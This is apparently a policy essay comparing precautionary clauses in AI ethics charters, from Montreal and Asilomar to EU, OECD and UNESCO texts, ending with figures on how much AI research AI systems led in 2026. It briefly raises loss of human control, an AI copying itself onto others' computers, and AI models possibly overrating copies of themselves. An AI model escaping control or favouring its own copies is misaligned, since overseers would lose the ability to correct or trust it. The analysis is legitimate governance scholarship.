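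The final list kept well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility. The drafters split justice into equity and inclusion, and added prudence, solidarity and environmental sustainability. They dropped knowledge as a separate value, although the democratic participation principle requires AI decisions to be intelligible and the autonomy principle promotes digital literacy.

The June progress report is the best evidence of where the prudence principle came from. It described citizens' worries about trust, reliability and security under a heading that ended "un principe de prudence?" One participant said that people may forget an algorithm can be wrong because it seems scientific, and concluded with the word "prudence". Others feared hacking and abuse. The final report then listed prudence among the new principles from the workshops.

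Citizens therefore raised the concerns, and at least one contributed the word "prudence", but the organisers turned these into a principle. That participant wanted people not to trust algorithms blindly, which is advice for users, whereas the final principle is addressed to developers. The progress report's section on prudence does not mention restricting the publication of algorithms, so the open-access clause may have come from the experts. Caution may also have been part of the original value of responsibility, because the online survey grouped its questions on that value under "Responsibility (Caution)".

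Some participants wanted stronger measures than the declaration contains. Every table agreed on the need for legal provisions, and the progress report mentions a proposal for a moratorium. One participant said that people care less about knowing whom to sue than about making sure "things don't go wrong in the first place". The prudence principle follows that preference for prevention, but it has no legal force and does not call for a moratorium.

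### Openness against prudence

The last clause of the democratic participation principle states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". According to the full Montréal Declaration report, when the survey asked the public whether the results of AI studies should be available, the answer was "positive beyond a shadow of a doubt". One respondent called keeping powerful results from bad actors a "total pipe dream" and thought that trying would only put good actors at a disadvantage.

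A researcher who finds a dangerous method therefore faces two conflicting instructions. The Montreal Declaration states that no principle ranks above another and that, as a rule, one principle's field of application sets the limits of the next. Under that rule, openness ends where misuse becomes dangerous and highly probable. The clause on research contains no such exception, although a neighbouring clause requires public authorities to publish the code of their decision-making algorithms unless misuse poses a high risk of serious danger.

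The conflict is smaller if "research" and "algorithm" mean different things. A laboratory could then publish a paper explaining how its system works and withhold the program. But a skilled team may be able to rebuild the program from a detailed paper, so this compromise works best against people with little expertise.

Under another clause of the declaration, code "must always be accessible to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders" for verification. A developer who follows the whole declaration would therefore withhold a dangerous system from the public but still let these groups inspect its code.

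Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, used the two Montreal clauses to examine how AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Aviv Ovadya at the Thoughtful Technology Project. They did not try to decide which clause should win. They suggested that people who disagree about publication usually hold different beliefs about three things:

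- **Risks.** Criminals might misuse open research, but restricting it could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and countries.
- **Efficacy.** If another group will soon build and release the same thing, withholding it achieves little. But even a delay could help if it gives people time to build defences.
- **Future needs.** If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, researchers should practise careful publication now, even on systems that don't need it.

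This is more useful than asking whether someone favours openness or prudence, because evidence can change some of these beliefs. For example, two researchers who disagree about efficacy could look at how long other groups took to reproduce earlier systems. Whittlestone and Ovadya accepted that some people value openness for its own sake, and those people would not change their minds because of such evidence.

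Whittlestone and Ovadya also argued that researchers can vary what they release, when, and to whom, and that few publish everything others would need to run or copy their systems. Biologists have specialist organisations that classify microbes by risk, and computer security has centres that manage the disclosure of dangerous information. AI had no equivalent, so a company could use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. They thought that independent institutions and established procedures would make this harder. They also suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, though they admitted that this is difficult when researchers are developing general abilities with many possible uses.

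### GPT-2 and the release of model weights

They used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, to show how heated the issue could become. OpenAI held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, but others openly criticized it. Zachary Lipton, for instance, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI published a small version with the announcement, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

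The Montreal clause would not clearly have required OpenAI to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model. The obvious fear was that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text, which may be very likely but does not clearly endanger public health or safety. The principle's main clause fits better, because OpenAI was anticipating a harmful use and acting to prevent it. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean that the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

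In 2026 the dispute is mostly about weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The Montreal clause refers to a system's "algorithm". Read narrowly, that word would exclude the weights, which are the most important part of a modern language model because they took a great deal of computing to produce, while the general design may already be public. The word has to include the weights to fit the spirit of the clause.

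Whittlestone and Ovadya's question about efficacy, applied to withholding weights, depends largely on the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. If comparable open weights appear six months later, a company that keeps its own private gives defenders about six months to prepare. That could be enough time to fix the software faults that the model is good at finding, but it is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. So the same lag could justify restricting a model because of one danger and make the restriction nearly useless against another.

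Publishing weights is also irreversible. A company that offers a model only through its own website can block a user or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. This is a serious problem for a clause that applies only when misuse is highly probable, because the evidence may arrive after the weights are public. The Rio Declaration names irreversible damage as a reason to act before the science is complete. The Montreal clause does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible releases.

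## Precaution in other charters, and how common it was

Several other bodies wrote clauses on uncertain harm. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics in February 2017, a few weeks after the Asilomar conference. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published two drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and 2017 and a first full edition in 2019. OpenAI published its *Charter* in April 2018, and The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, issued the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* that October. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in spring 2019, and the *Beijing AI Principles* and the OECD's recommendation on AI appeared the same season. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics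 of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021.

| Clause | Harm | Evidence | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, Risks principle (2017) | Any risk, especially catastrophic or existential ones | An estimate of expected impact | Planning and mitigation in proportion | Nobody named; "must" |
| European Parliament (2017) | Safety risks of robots and AI | The precautionary principle, not defined | Safety evaluation before products reach the market | The Commission must give reasons if it declines |
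| IEEE drafts (2016–17) | Unintended behaviour of very capable systems | None stated | Early safety work and review boards | Voluntary advice to engineers |
| OpenAI *Charter* (2018) | A race to AGI that leaves no time for safety | A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and help the rival | OpenAI binds itself; "we commit" |
| *Universal Guidelines* (2018) | Loss of human control | Control "is no longer possible" | Terminate the system | The institution that established it; no enforcement |
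| EU expert group (2019) | Harm to people, society or the environment | The magnitude of the risk | Safety measures in proportion | Voluntary for developers and users |
| *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) | "Potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence | None stated | Research and "strategic designs" | Nobody named; "should" |
| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | "Unreasonable" safety risk | Normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions | Continuous risk management; since 2024, ways to override or shut down systems | Governments adhere; not legally binding |
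| UNESCO (2021) | Harm to people, rights, society or ecosystems | Harm is possible | Risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm | Member states, voluntarily |

The Asilomar principle covers the widest range of harm, since it applies to every risk and singles out threats to human survival. Other charters went further in other respects. OpenAI and The Public Voice named a specific action, which was to stop. The European Parliament and UNESCO asked for evidence before use, and governments support the OECD and UNESCO texts.

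### Precaution by name

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) calls for robots and AI to move from research to the market "after appropriate safety evaluations in compliance with the precautionary principle". It also asks the Commission for common criteria, under the same principle, for choosing where member states would permit experiments with robots. It treats tests on roads and in cities as essential for finding risks, so it leaves room for trying a self-driving car in traffic, which the Montreal testing clause, taken literally, would forbid.

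The phrase has a legal meaning in the European Union that it would not have had at Asilomar. The EU treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy, and a Commission communication of 2000 explains how officials should apply it. Under the communication, precautionary measures should be proportionate and consistent with measures already taken for similar risks. Officials should revise them as the science develops, and may decide who has to produce the missing evidence. A regulator assessing a new care robot could find there much of the guidance that the resolution leaves out.

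Elsewhere in the resolution, members used the language of caution to protect the technology from regulation. They recommended a "gradualist, pragmatic and cautious approach" to future EU initiatives so that lawmakers would not stifle innovation, and said that rules on liability and transparency must not affect research. They also accepted that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term and thought it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", but they attached no specific measure to that guarantee. They preferred to start legislating with civil liability, or who pays when a robot causes damage, which is mostly amelioration in Turner and Hartzell's terms.

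The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Commission did not have to follow it but had to explain any refusal, Insurance Journal (2017) reported. This duty is light, but it is more than the Asilomar list requires, since companies can ignore that list without explanation.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a clearer rule on evidence. The environment section of their recommendation calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards can justify its use. Without that evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". Suppose a water company wants AI software to run its reservoirs and claims that this will save energy. The company would have to show that the software works or that the safeguards are good enough, and critics would not have to show that it will cause a flood. The Wingspread participants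 put the burden of proof on the proponent too, but they were concerned with safety, while UNESCO's drafters also asked about benefits.

UNESCO's general clause on harm is broader and vaguer. Under it, people should assess the risk and take preventive measures whenever harm is possible. Almost any system could cause some harm, so the clause depends on a companion principle of proportionality to keep its demands reasonable. UNESCO also addressed irreversibility, which the Montreal drafters had overlooked in their open-access clause. Under UNESCO's text, a human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death.

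### Promises to stop

Most of the early clauses concern research, planning or safeguards while the work goes on, but in its *Charter* OpenAI promised to give up its own project in certain circumstances. It was concerned that the last stage of building AGI might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

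Unlike the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter gave a figure. It measures how close a rival is to success, so using it requires a forecast but not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

The promise also has gaps, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the rival has to be ahead. If OpenAI's leaders gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and themselves 65%, they could reasonably say that the promise does not apply. If every developer rates itself slightly ahead, or distrusts the others' values, nobody stops. And if OpenAI did stop, the rival would carry on with OpenAI's help, so the promise reduces racing but does not delay AGI by a set time.

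The Public Voice coalition addressed a different danger. Under the last of its twelve guidelines, an institution that has established an AI system has "an affirmative obligation to terminate the system" if human control is no longer possible. The obligation applies even if the system has not hurt anybody. It is stronger than anything on the Asilomar list in two of the four parts, because it names who must act and prescribes an act that anyone can check.

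The duty's weakness is the evidence it requires, since it begins only once control has been lost. By the distinction that Sandin and colleagues drew, this makes it closer to prevention than to precaution. It may also begin too late. A bank can still cut the power to a trading program that ignores instructions, but an institution whose program has copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers may be unable to carry out the duty.

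The OECD's 2019 AI Principles asked that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk" and that those who build and run them manage risks continuously. In 2024, governments added that mechanisms should exist to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". People therefore have to prepare ways to stop a system while they still control it, and a risk of harm is enough to justify using them. But the qualification "as appropriate" weakens this duty, and governments agreed to the addition only after ChatGPT had changed the debate.

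### Planning for AGI, and leaving it out

The IEEE drafts included a chapter on the safety and beneficence of AGI and superintelligence. The committee that wrote it warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that engineers may find it hard to make such systems safe after they are built. It recommended review boards for projects to build very capable systems. Unlike Capability Caution, this advice gives engineers something to do while the limits of AI are unknown.

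The 2019 edition has no such chapter. Lack of space does not explain the omission, since Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted 108,092 words in that edition and 40,915 in the first draft. The 2019 edition does include a general principle that creators of autonomous systems "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation. The wording is strong, but nobody can guard against all potential misuses, so a company has to decide for itself which ones matter.

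The *Beijing AI Principles* took the opposite approach the same spring. Their clause on long-term planning encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and consideration of "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to write the principles. A few months earlier, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) had criticized most charters for not covering AGI and had recommended long-term strategic design for it. The Beijing clause is more specific about the harm than the Asilomar Risks principle, but it calls for less, because a government could comply by funding a few researchers.

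Some drafters made the kind of assumption that Capability Caution warns against. IBM wrote in its 2017 principles, quoted by Zeng and colleagues, that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". It published the principles in the month of the Asilomar conference, yet two IBM researchers supported Capability Caution. A company can consistently hold both positions if it thinks that highly capable systems will never have purposes of their own. But this is a strong claim about future AI, and it was part of IBM's reason for emphasizing the augmentation of human intelligence.

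### The dispute in the EU expert group

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, counts 52 experts in his slides (Metzinger, 2019), of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December, and the public sent in more than 500 comments before the consultation closed on 1 February 2019. The Commission released the final text on 8 April.

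In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the five AI4People principles, including "do no harm". It advised organisations to involve an internal and an external ethics expert in a system's design, development and use, because AI might have "unknown and unintended consequences". The group also listed "critical concerns" on which its members had not reached consensus. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), these included covert AI systems, the mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and potential longer-term concerns. The examples of longer-term concerns were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The group asked the public to comment on the whole list.

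The final guidelines contain the closest European equivalent of the Risks principle. They tell organisations to mitigate risks "proportionately to the magnitude of the risk", including harms that are hard to anticipate or measure. According to cep, a German think tank, the safety requirement likewise says that a system's level of safety should be proportionate to the risk it poses. cep also reports that people must test a system more extensively if they can oversee it less. For example, a program that adjusts insulin doses would need more safeguards than one that recommends films, and more testing if no nurse checks the doses.

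The expert group's wording is better than Asilomar's in one respect, because it matches results to the risk, as the biologists did in 1975, and not just efforts. But the group did not define "magnitude", so it is unclear whether a tiny chance of an enormous disaster counts as a large risk or a small one.

The passage on longer-term concerns could have answered that question, but the group cut it back. In the short paragraph left in the final text, the group accepts that people should consider such concerns because of possible "unknown unknowns" and calls for regular assessments. The group moved the examples to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reported that the section had "disappeared completely" except for the footnote. This exaggerates the cut, but the remaining paragraph doesn't specify what to assess.

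The first part of Metzinger's account concerns red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had commissioned him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, the two proposed banning autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI that operates in disguise. Industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had secured its removal. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. In slides from March, before the guidelines came out, Metzinger had already noted that no non-negotiable red lines were left, and he objected that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

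The reported opposition to the long-term passage came from academics. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article quotes neither of them. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but argued that people should not ignore them. Price later made a similar argument about extinction.

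Metzinger had wanted much more than attention. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?*, a 2018 paper with policy recommendations, he proposed that the EU ban all research that "risks or directly aims at" creating artificial consciousness, which the paper calls synthetic phenomenology. He reasoned that people could copy conscious systems on a vast scale and so multiply suffering. His proposal is far stronger than any clause in the table because a mere risk would trigger the ban. But there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, so officials could not easily say which research carried the risk.

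Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, wrote that he and Metzinger had collaborated on text for the guidelines, that the group did not adopt this text, and that he shared Metzinger's disappointment. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that they ignored long-term risks, but he also described them as the best in the world on the subject.

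A month later Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, cited Metzinger's article among the criticisms that "can be countered". To complaints that the guidelines were unenforceable and too general, he replied that ethics can shape new laws or act as a guide where there are none, and that the guidelines gave Europe a common standard when more than 70 competing lists of principles already existed. He did not discuss long-term risks or the reported threat to withdraw. In a 2016 *Aeon* essay he had argued that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible, which suggests why he might have opposed the passage.

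Floridi also supported some precaution. In the same reply, he insisted that AI "should never be beta-tested on humans or the environment", a stricter rule than most charters contain. He and Metzinger both wanted people to act before harm occurred, but they disagreed about which harms were realistic enough to mention. The expert group, faced with the same lack of consensus that prompted Capability Caution, moved the disputed examples to a footnote.

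The guidelines are not binding. An experiment described by Hagendorff casts doubt on Floridi's claim that ethics can act as a guide without law. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven decisions on matters such as user data and honesty to customers. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. The experiment covered individual choices in invented cases, so it does not show what a company would do under public pressure.

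The expert group returned to precaution in its policy recommendations of June 2019, proposing that regulators sort AI systems into classes of risk and respond more strongly the higher the impact or probability of harm. For unacceptable risks or threats of substantial harm, it recommended an approach based on the precautionary principle. Because the recommendations were advice to lawmakers, they had a more direct route to becoming law than the ethics guidelines, and the EU AI Act later also used classes of risk. The same experts, including the industry members, could therefore agree on strong precaution when the harms were already present.

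### What the surveys counted

By the end of 2018 there were enough charters for researchers to compare them systematically. None of the three main surveys counted precautionary clauses as such, so each gives only indirect evidence of how common those clauses were.

| Survey | Documents | Nearest category | Share | What the category leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues (2018) | 27 | AGI or superintelligence | Fewer than half | Whether the clause asks for caution |
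| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) | 84 | Non-maleficence | 60 of 84 | How many concern harms that are possible but unproven |
| Hagendorff (2019) | 21 | Safety and cybersecurity | 15 of 21 | Whether the harms include extreme ones |

Zeng and colleagues searched for keywords and words with similar meanings, and marked a topic as covered if any of its terms appeared in a document. For AGI, the keywords were "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence". This method would miss the Montreal prudence principle, which contains none of those words, and would wrongly count a sentence declaring superintelligence impossible. The Asilomar list qualifies through "superintelligence" in principle 23, since principles 19 to 22 contain none of the keywords. The survey included only the general principles from the 2017 IEEE draft, so it left out the draft's chapter on AGI.

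*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. Non-maleficence appeared in 60 of the documents (71%), behind transparency (73) and justice (68). The paper treated precaution as one of several words that signal non-maleficence, including safety, security and prevention. A charter that only promised protection from hackers would therefore count the same as one that asked developers to prove a system safe, so 71% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of charters with a precautionary clause.

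The figures suggest that most drafters asked people to avoid harm, far fewer told them what to do when a harm was uncertain, and fewer still mentioned AGI. The second group is the hardest to count. Counting it would require rereading the documents and applying a fixed test, such as whether a clause still requires something when nobody has shown that the harm will happen.

### Why Hagendorff found no existential threats

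Hagendorff wrote that the "most striking aspect" of the 21 guidelines he reviewed was that none discusses the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats. But his sample includes the *Asilomar AI Principles*, and principle 21 explicitly mentions existential risks.

His rule for counting issues does not explain the difference. He marked an issue as present only if a document discussed it in at least one paragraph, but he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. The Asilomar list has 646 words by his count, and he credited it with twelve other issues based on single sentences. By the same standard, he should have counted existential risk.

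The more likely explanation is that he never coded the subject. His table has 22 rows, from privacy to the hidden costs of AI, and none covers existential risk or AGI. He made the claim in his discussion of omissions and had no table entries to check it against. He may also have been thinking mainly of malevolent AGI, a system that wants to hurt people, which the Asilomar drafters did not describe. That reading would make only half of his sentence correct, because he also wrote "or existential threats".

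Besides Asilomar, his sample contains at least three counterexamples. The *OpenAI Charter* is about making AGI safe from beginning to end. The *Beijing AI Principles* name the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and the 2016 IEEE draft gives them a chapter, which is too much to exclude as an isolated mention. So at least four of the 21 documents, or about one in five, mention the danger. The White House report of October 2016, also in the sample, discusses superintelligence too, though only to play it down.

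Hagendorff suggested that the topic was missing because most guidelines came from people with a background in computer science, while fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience. The Asilomar list gives this little support, because its signatories included computer scientists who took the risk seriously, such as Selman and Yampolskiy. In the EU expert group, one philosopher argued for keeping the long-term passage and another reportedly argued for removing it, so professional background does not predict people's views well there either.

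## Who agreed to the Asilomar principles, and whether they acted on them

Future of Life Institute staff called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" in a 2018 news release, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*. They were counting endorsements, which do not commit anyone to a particular action. The significance of the endorsements depends on how the organisers arrived at the wording and on what AI companies did once a principle applied to them.

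### A 90% vote

The organisers compiled a long list of opinions from the reports they had reviewed and merged those that overlapped. They then surveyed the people coming to the conference and revised the list heavily, as respondents had suggested changes and extra principles. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list in detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, the groups wrote several new principles, improved others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of attendees.

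Under such a rule, 11 opponents out of 100 voters can remove a sentence. Suppose that 60 of the 100 think AI will probably surpass humans this century, 25 doubt it and 15 have no opinion. The sentence "AI will probably surpass humans, so developers must prepare" would get about 60 votes. "People should not assume that AI cannot surpass humans" could get all 100, because the doubters can agree to it without changing their view. The version of a principle that commits people to the least therefore has the best chance of passing. This is how Dan Weld could sign a list containing Capability Caution while disliking what it seemed to imply.

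The high bar also prevented a bare majority from imposing its views, so critics cannot call the list the programme of one faction among the attendees. But it favoured statements that are hard to oppose. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who worried about tiny probabilities, asked "Who can object to the safety one?" when Conn interviewed him. His reservation was that the drafters might have treated safety as a purely technical problem, when people could still misuse a system that worked perfectly.

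Sources disagree about how many people voted. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* puts attendance at more than 100, while Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, put it at over 1,000. The smaller figure is more plausible for an invitation-only meeting that worked in small groups. If it is right, roughly a hundred people settled the text. The thousands who signed later could only endorse the list as a whole, so a signature is weaker evidence of support for any one principle than the vote was.

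### The signatures

The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures to the principles. A 2023 California legislative resolution, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), divides them into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, a little under a third, and 3,923 others. Most people signed early. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had sent its executive director and all three co-founders to the conference, reported over 1,500 signatures by 31 January 2017 (CSER 2017). The total was above 3,800 by August 2018. It has not changed since June 2023, although the institute still invites people to sign.

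The legislators described the 3,923 signatories as "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The institute calls them only "others", and anyone can add their name through its website. Some certainly were leaders, but the total does not show how many.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the clearest example of a company head who signed. The institute's 2018 release also names Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI at the time of the conference, Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple, and mentions research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI. The signatories it names are all individuals, and an employee's signature does not bind the employer or whoever runs the company next. Anthropic, which now builds some of the most capable systems, was not founded until 2021.

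### What California endorsed

California Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution in April 2018 expressing the legislature's support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy on it. He told Techwire, which covers government technology, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles. The signatures thus became a reason for the endorsement, which the institute could then cite as further support. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, and the Secretary of State filed it on 7 September.

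The California measure was a concurrent resolution, a statement that both houses approve, though the institute announced that the state had "adopted legislation", which suggests a law. Such a resolution does not have "the force or effect of law" and never goes to the governor for a decision, according to Capitol Weekly, a newspaper on state politics. It takes effect only after both houses have approved it and it has been filed, according to the California Secretary of State. The institute acknowledged in the same release that the principles create no enforceable rules.

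Supporters also had different hopes for the endorsement. Kiley said it would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work, wanted new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". A state could pursue both aims for a while, but a company that slows down for safety may lose some of its competitive advantage.

The second resolution endorsing the principles, in 2023, passed the Assembly but not the Senate. The Assembly approved it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. The Senate referred it to its judiciary committee nine days later, and it went no further. The Assembly vote was on the consent calendar, a list of measures that members expect to pass without debate, and no organisation had registered support or opposition.

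The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), an analysis for members, suggests that even the staff did not read the precautionary clauses closely. It says the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" described in a statement on extinction that AI company heads had signed that May. Yet the resolution quotes in full principle 21, which names existential risks. The analysis also presents the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, which none of the 23 mentions.

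The same analysis listed four bills that, unlike the resolution, would have required work. Appropriations committees, which review the cost of bills, had held back one that would have set up a state office for AI and another that would have created a legal framework for automated decision tools. The sponsor of a third, for a working group on AI, had postponed it to the following year. The fourth, for an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, was waiting for a hearing. The resolution, which cost nothing, passed the Assembly unanimously a month later.

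### Objections to the process

Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar process let the institute set the agenda and gave industry more control over how governments regulate AI. The public could read the finished principles but had no part in writing them. Blue and Hogan name several well-known critics of the AI industry, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, who neither attended the conference nor signed the principles. The Montreal organisers, by comparison, put their draft values to more than 500 people.

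They also compare the meeting with its 1975 model. Publicly funded scientists led that one, and they discussed laboratory hazards that they understood well. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a voluntary moratorium on the research, and scientists observed it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the meeting's containment rules a condition of funding, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The AI researchers who met in 2017 had not paused any research beforehand, and no funder enforced their principles afterwards. Berg warned in 2008 that scientists from public institutions have to act early, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By 2017 several of the best-known AI researchers worked for technology companies.

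Blue and Hogan are less convincing about the content of the principles. They write that many conference sessions dealt with ways to circumvent regulation, but the session description they quote is about updating laws and treaties "to keep pace with AI". They also say that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, but Principle 23 only sets conditions on developing superintelligence, and Capability Caution leaves open how capable AI can become.

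Their point about control is better supported. None of the 23 principles gives regulators or the public a general power to inspect AI systems. Principle 8 provides for an audit by a "competent human authority", but only when a system takes part in court decisions. Principle 6 says that systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible" but does not specify who should verify this.

Bill Hibbard, who writes about the ethics of AI, refused to sign because the principles required explanations only for harm and for court decisions. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency...*, Hibbard (2017) argued that everyone should know what each advanced system is for and how it works. Otherwise, he wrote, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities fairly.

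Hibbard expected the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that data gives developers a more lasting advantage than algorithms do, and that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity. The first reply no longer holds up well, because anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model needs neither the data nor the algorithms. The second is still useful, since training the largest models takes enormous amounts of power. Hibbard could also have asked for less disclosure, because a company can report a system's purpose and test results to a regulator without publishing how to build it.

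The institute had invited Hibbard to its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, where he thought he or his co-authors could have argued for a strong transparency principle. They might well have lost, because companies that regard their methods as trade secrets had staff at the meeting and just over a tenth of the attendees could block any proposal.

Lin complained to Gizmodo, in a passage reposted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, that the meeting was setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". Civil engineers, doctors and lawyers need training and a licence, so a professional body can punish a member who breaks its code. Anyone who can write code can work on AI, which Lin thought would make a code of ethics very hard to impose. This problem matters less for the principles on advanced AI, because only a few companies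 can afford to train the most capable systems, and a government could regulate those companies without licensing every programmer.

### The case for asking experts

The organisers defended expert agreement partly because they thought that people who take part in developing AI have a duty to shape it for the best. Lin made a similar argument about responsibility, quoting the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that scientists should "forego experiments that are risky or unethical". The institute also expected common understanding to improve when experts from different countries and from both industry and academia met. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, praised the AI community's "strong leadership" and hoped that more partners from around the world would join in.

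Lin signed partly because he saw the Asilomar list as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier advice on AI from Stanford, the IEEE and the White House. A list that draws on many others is less likely to reflect only one institution's concerns.

These are good reasons to consult the people who build AI, but they do not show that builders should decide alone. The record of other expert meetings is mixed as well. In 2015 scientists, ethicists and lawyers held a meeting modelled on the 1975 conference to discuss editing human embryos. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos anyway. Lin expected AI principles to be ignored in the same way. He called norms "much better than nothing" but did not want them to be the main line of defence.

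### What the Self-Improvement principle covers

The Self-Improvement principle is the easiest of the four longer-term clauses on precaution to compare with what companies were doing in 2026. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

The word "could" means nobody has to show that rapid improvement will happen. But "designed to" narrows the principle. A company might build a general coding assistant, use it to write most of the next model, and truthfully say it had only designed an assistant. The drafters also didn't specify what harm they feared, who should impose the measures or what would count as strict.

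The principle can be read narrowly, as covering only a program that rewrites itself without human help, or broadly, as also covering a company whose current model does much of the work on its successor. The broad reading fits the drafters' concern with rapid change, because having people approve each step may not slow development much if the model does nearly everything else.

### How much AI research AI does

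In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work.

Anthropic made these measurements itself and noted that its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. If the models tend to overrate work by other copies of themselves, the share is too high.

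The share is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none. The rest would still take 74% of the original time, so all the work would get done at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or much smaller if its work needs a lot of checking.

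OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

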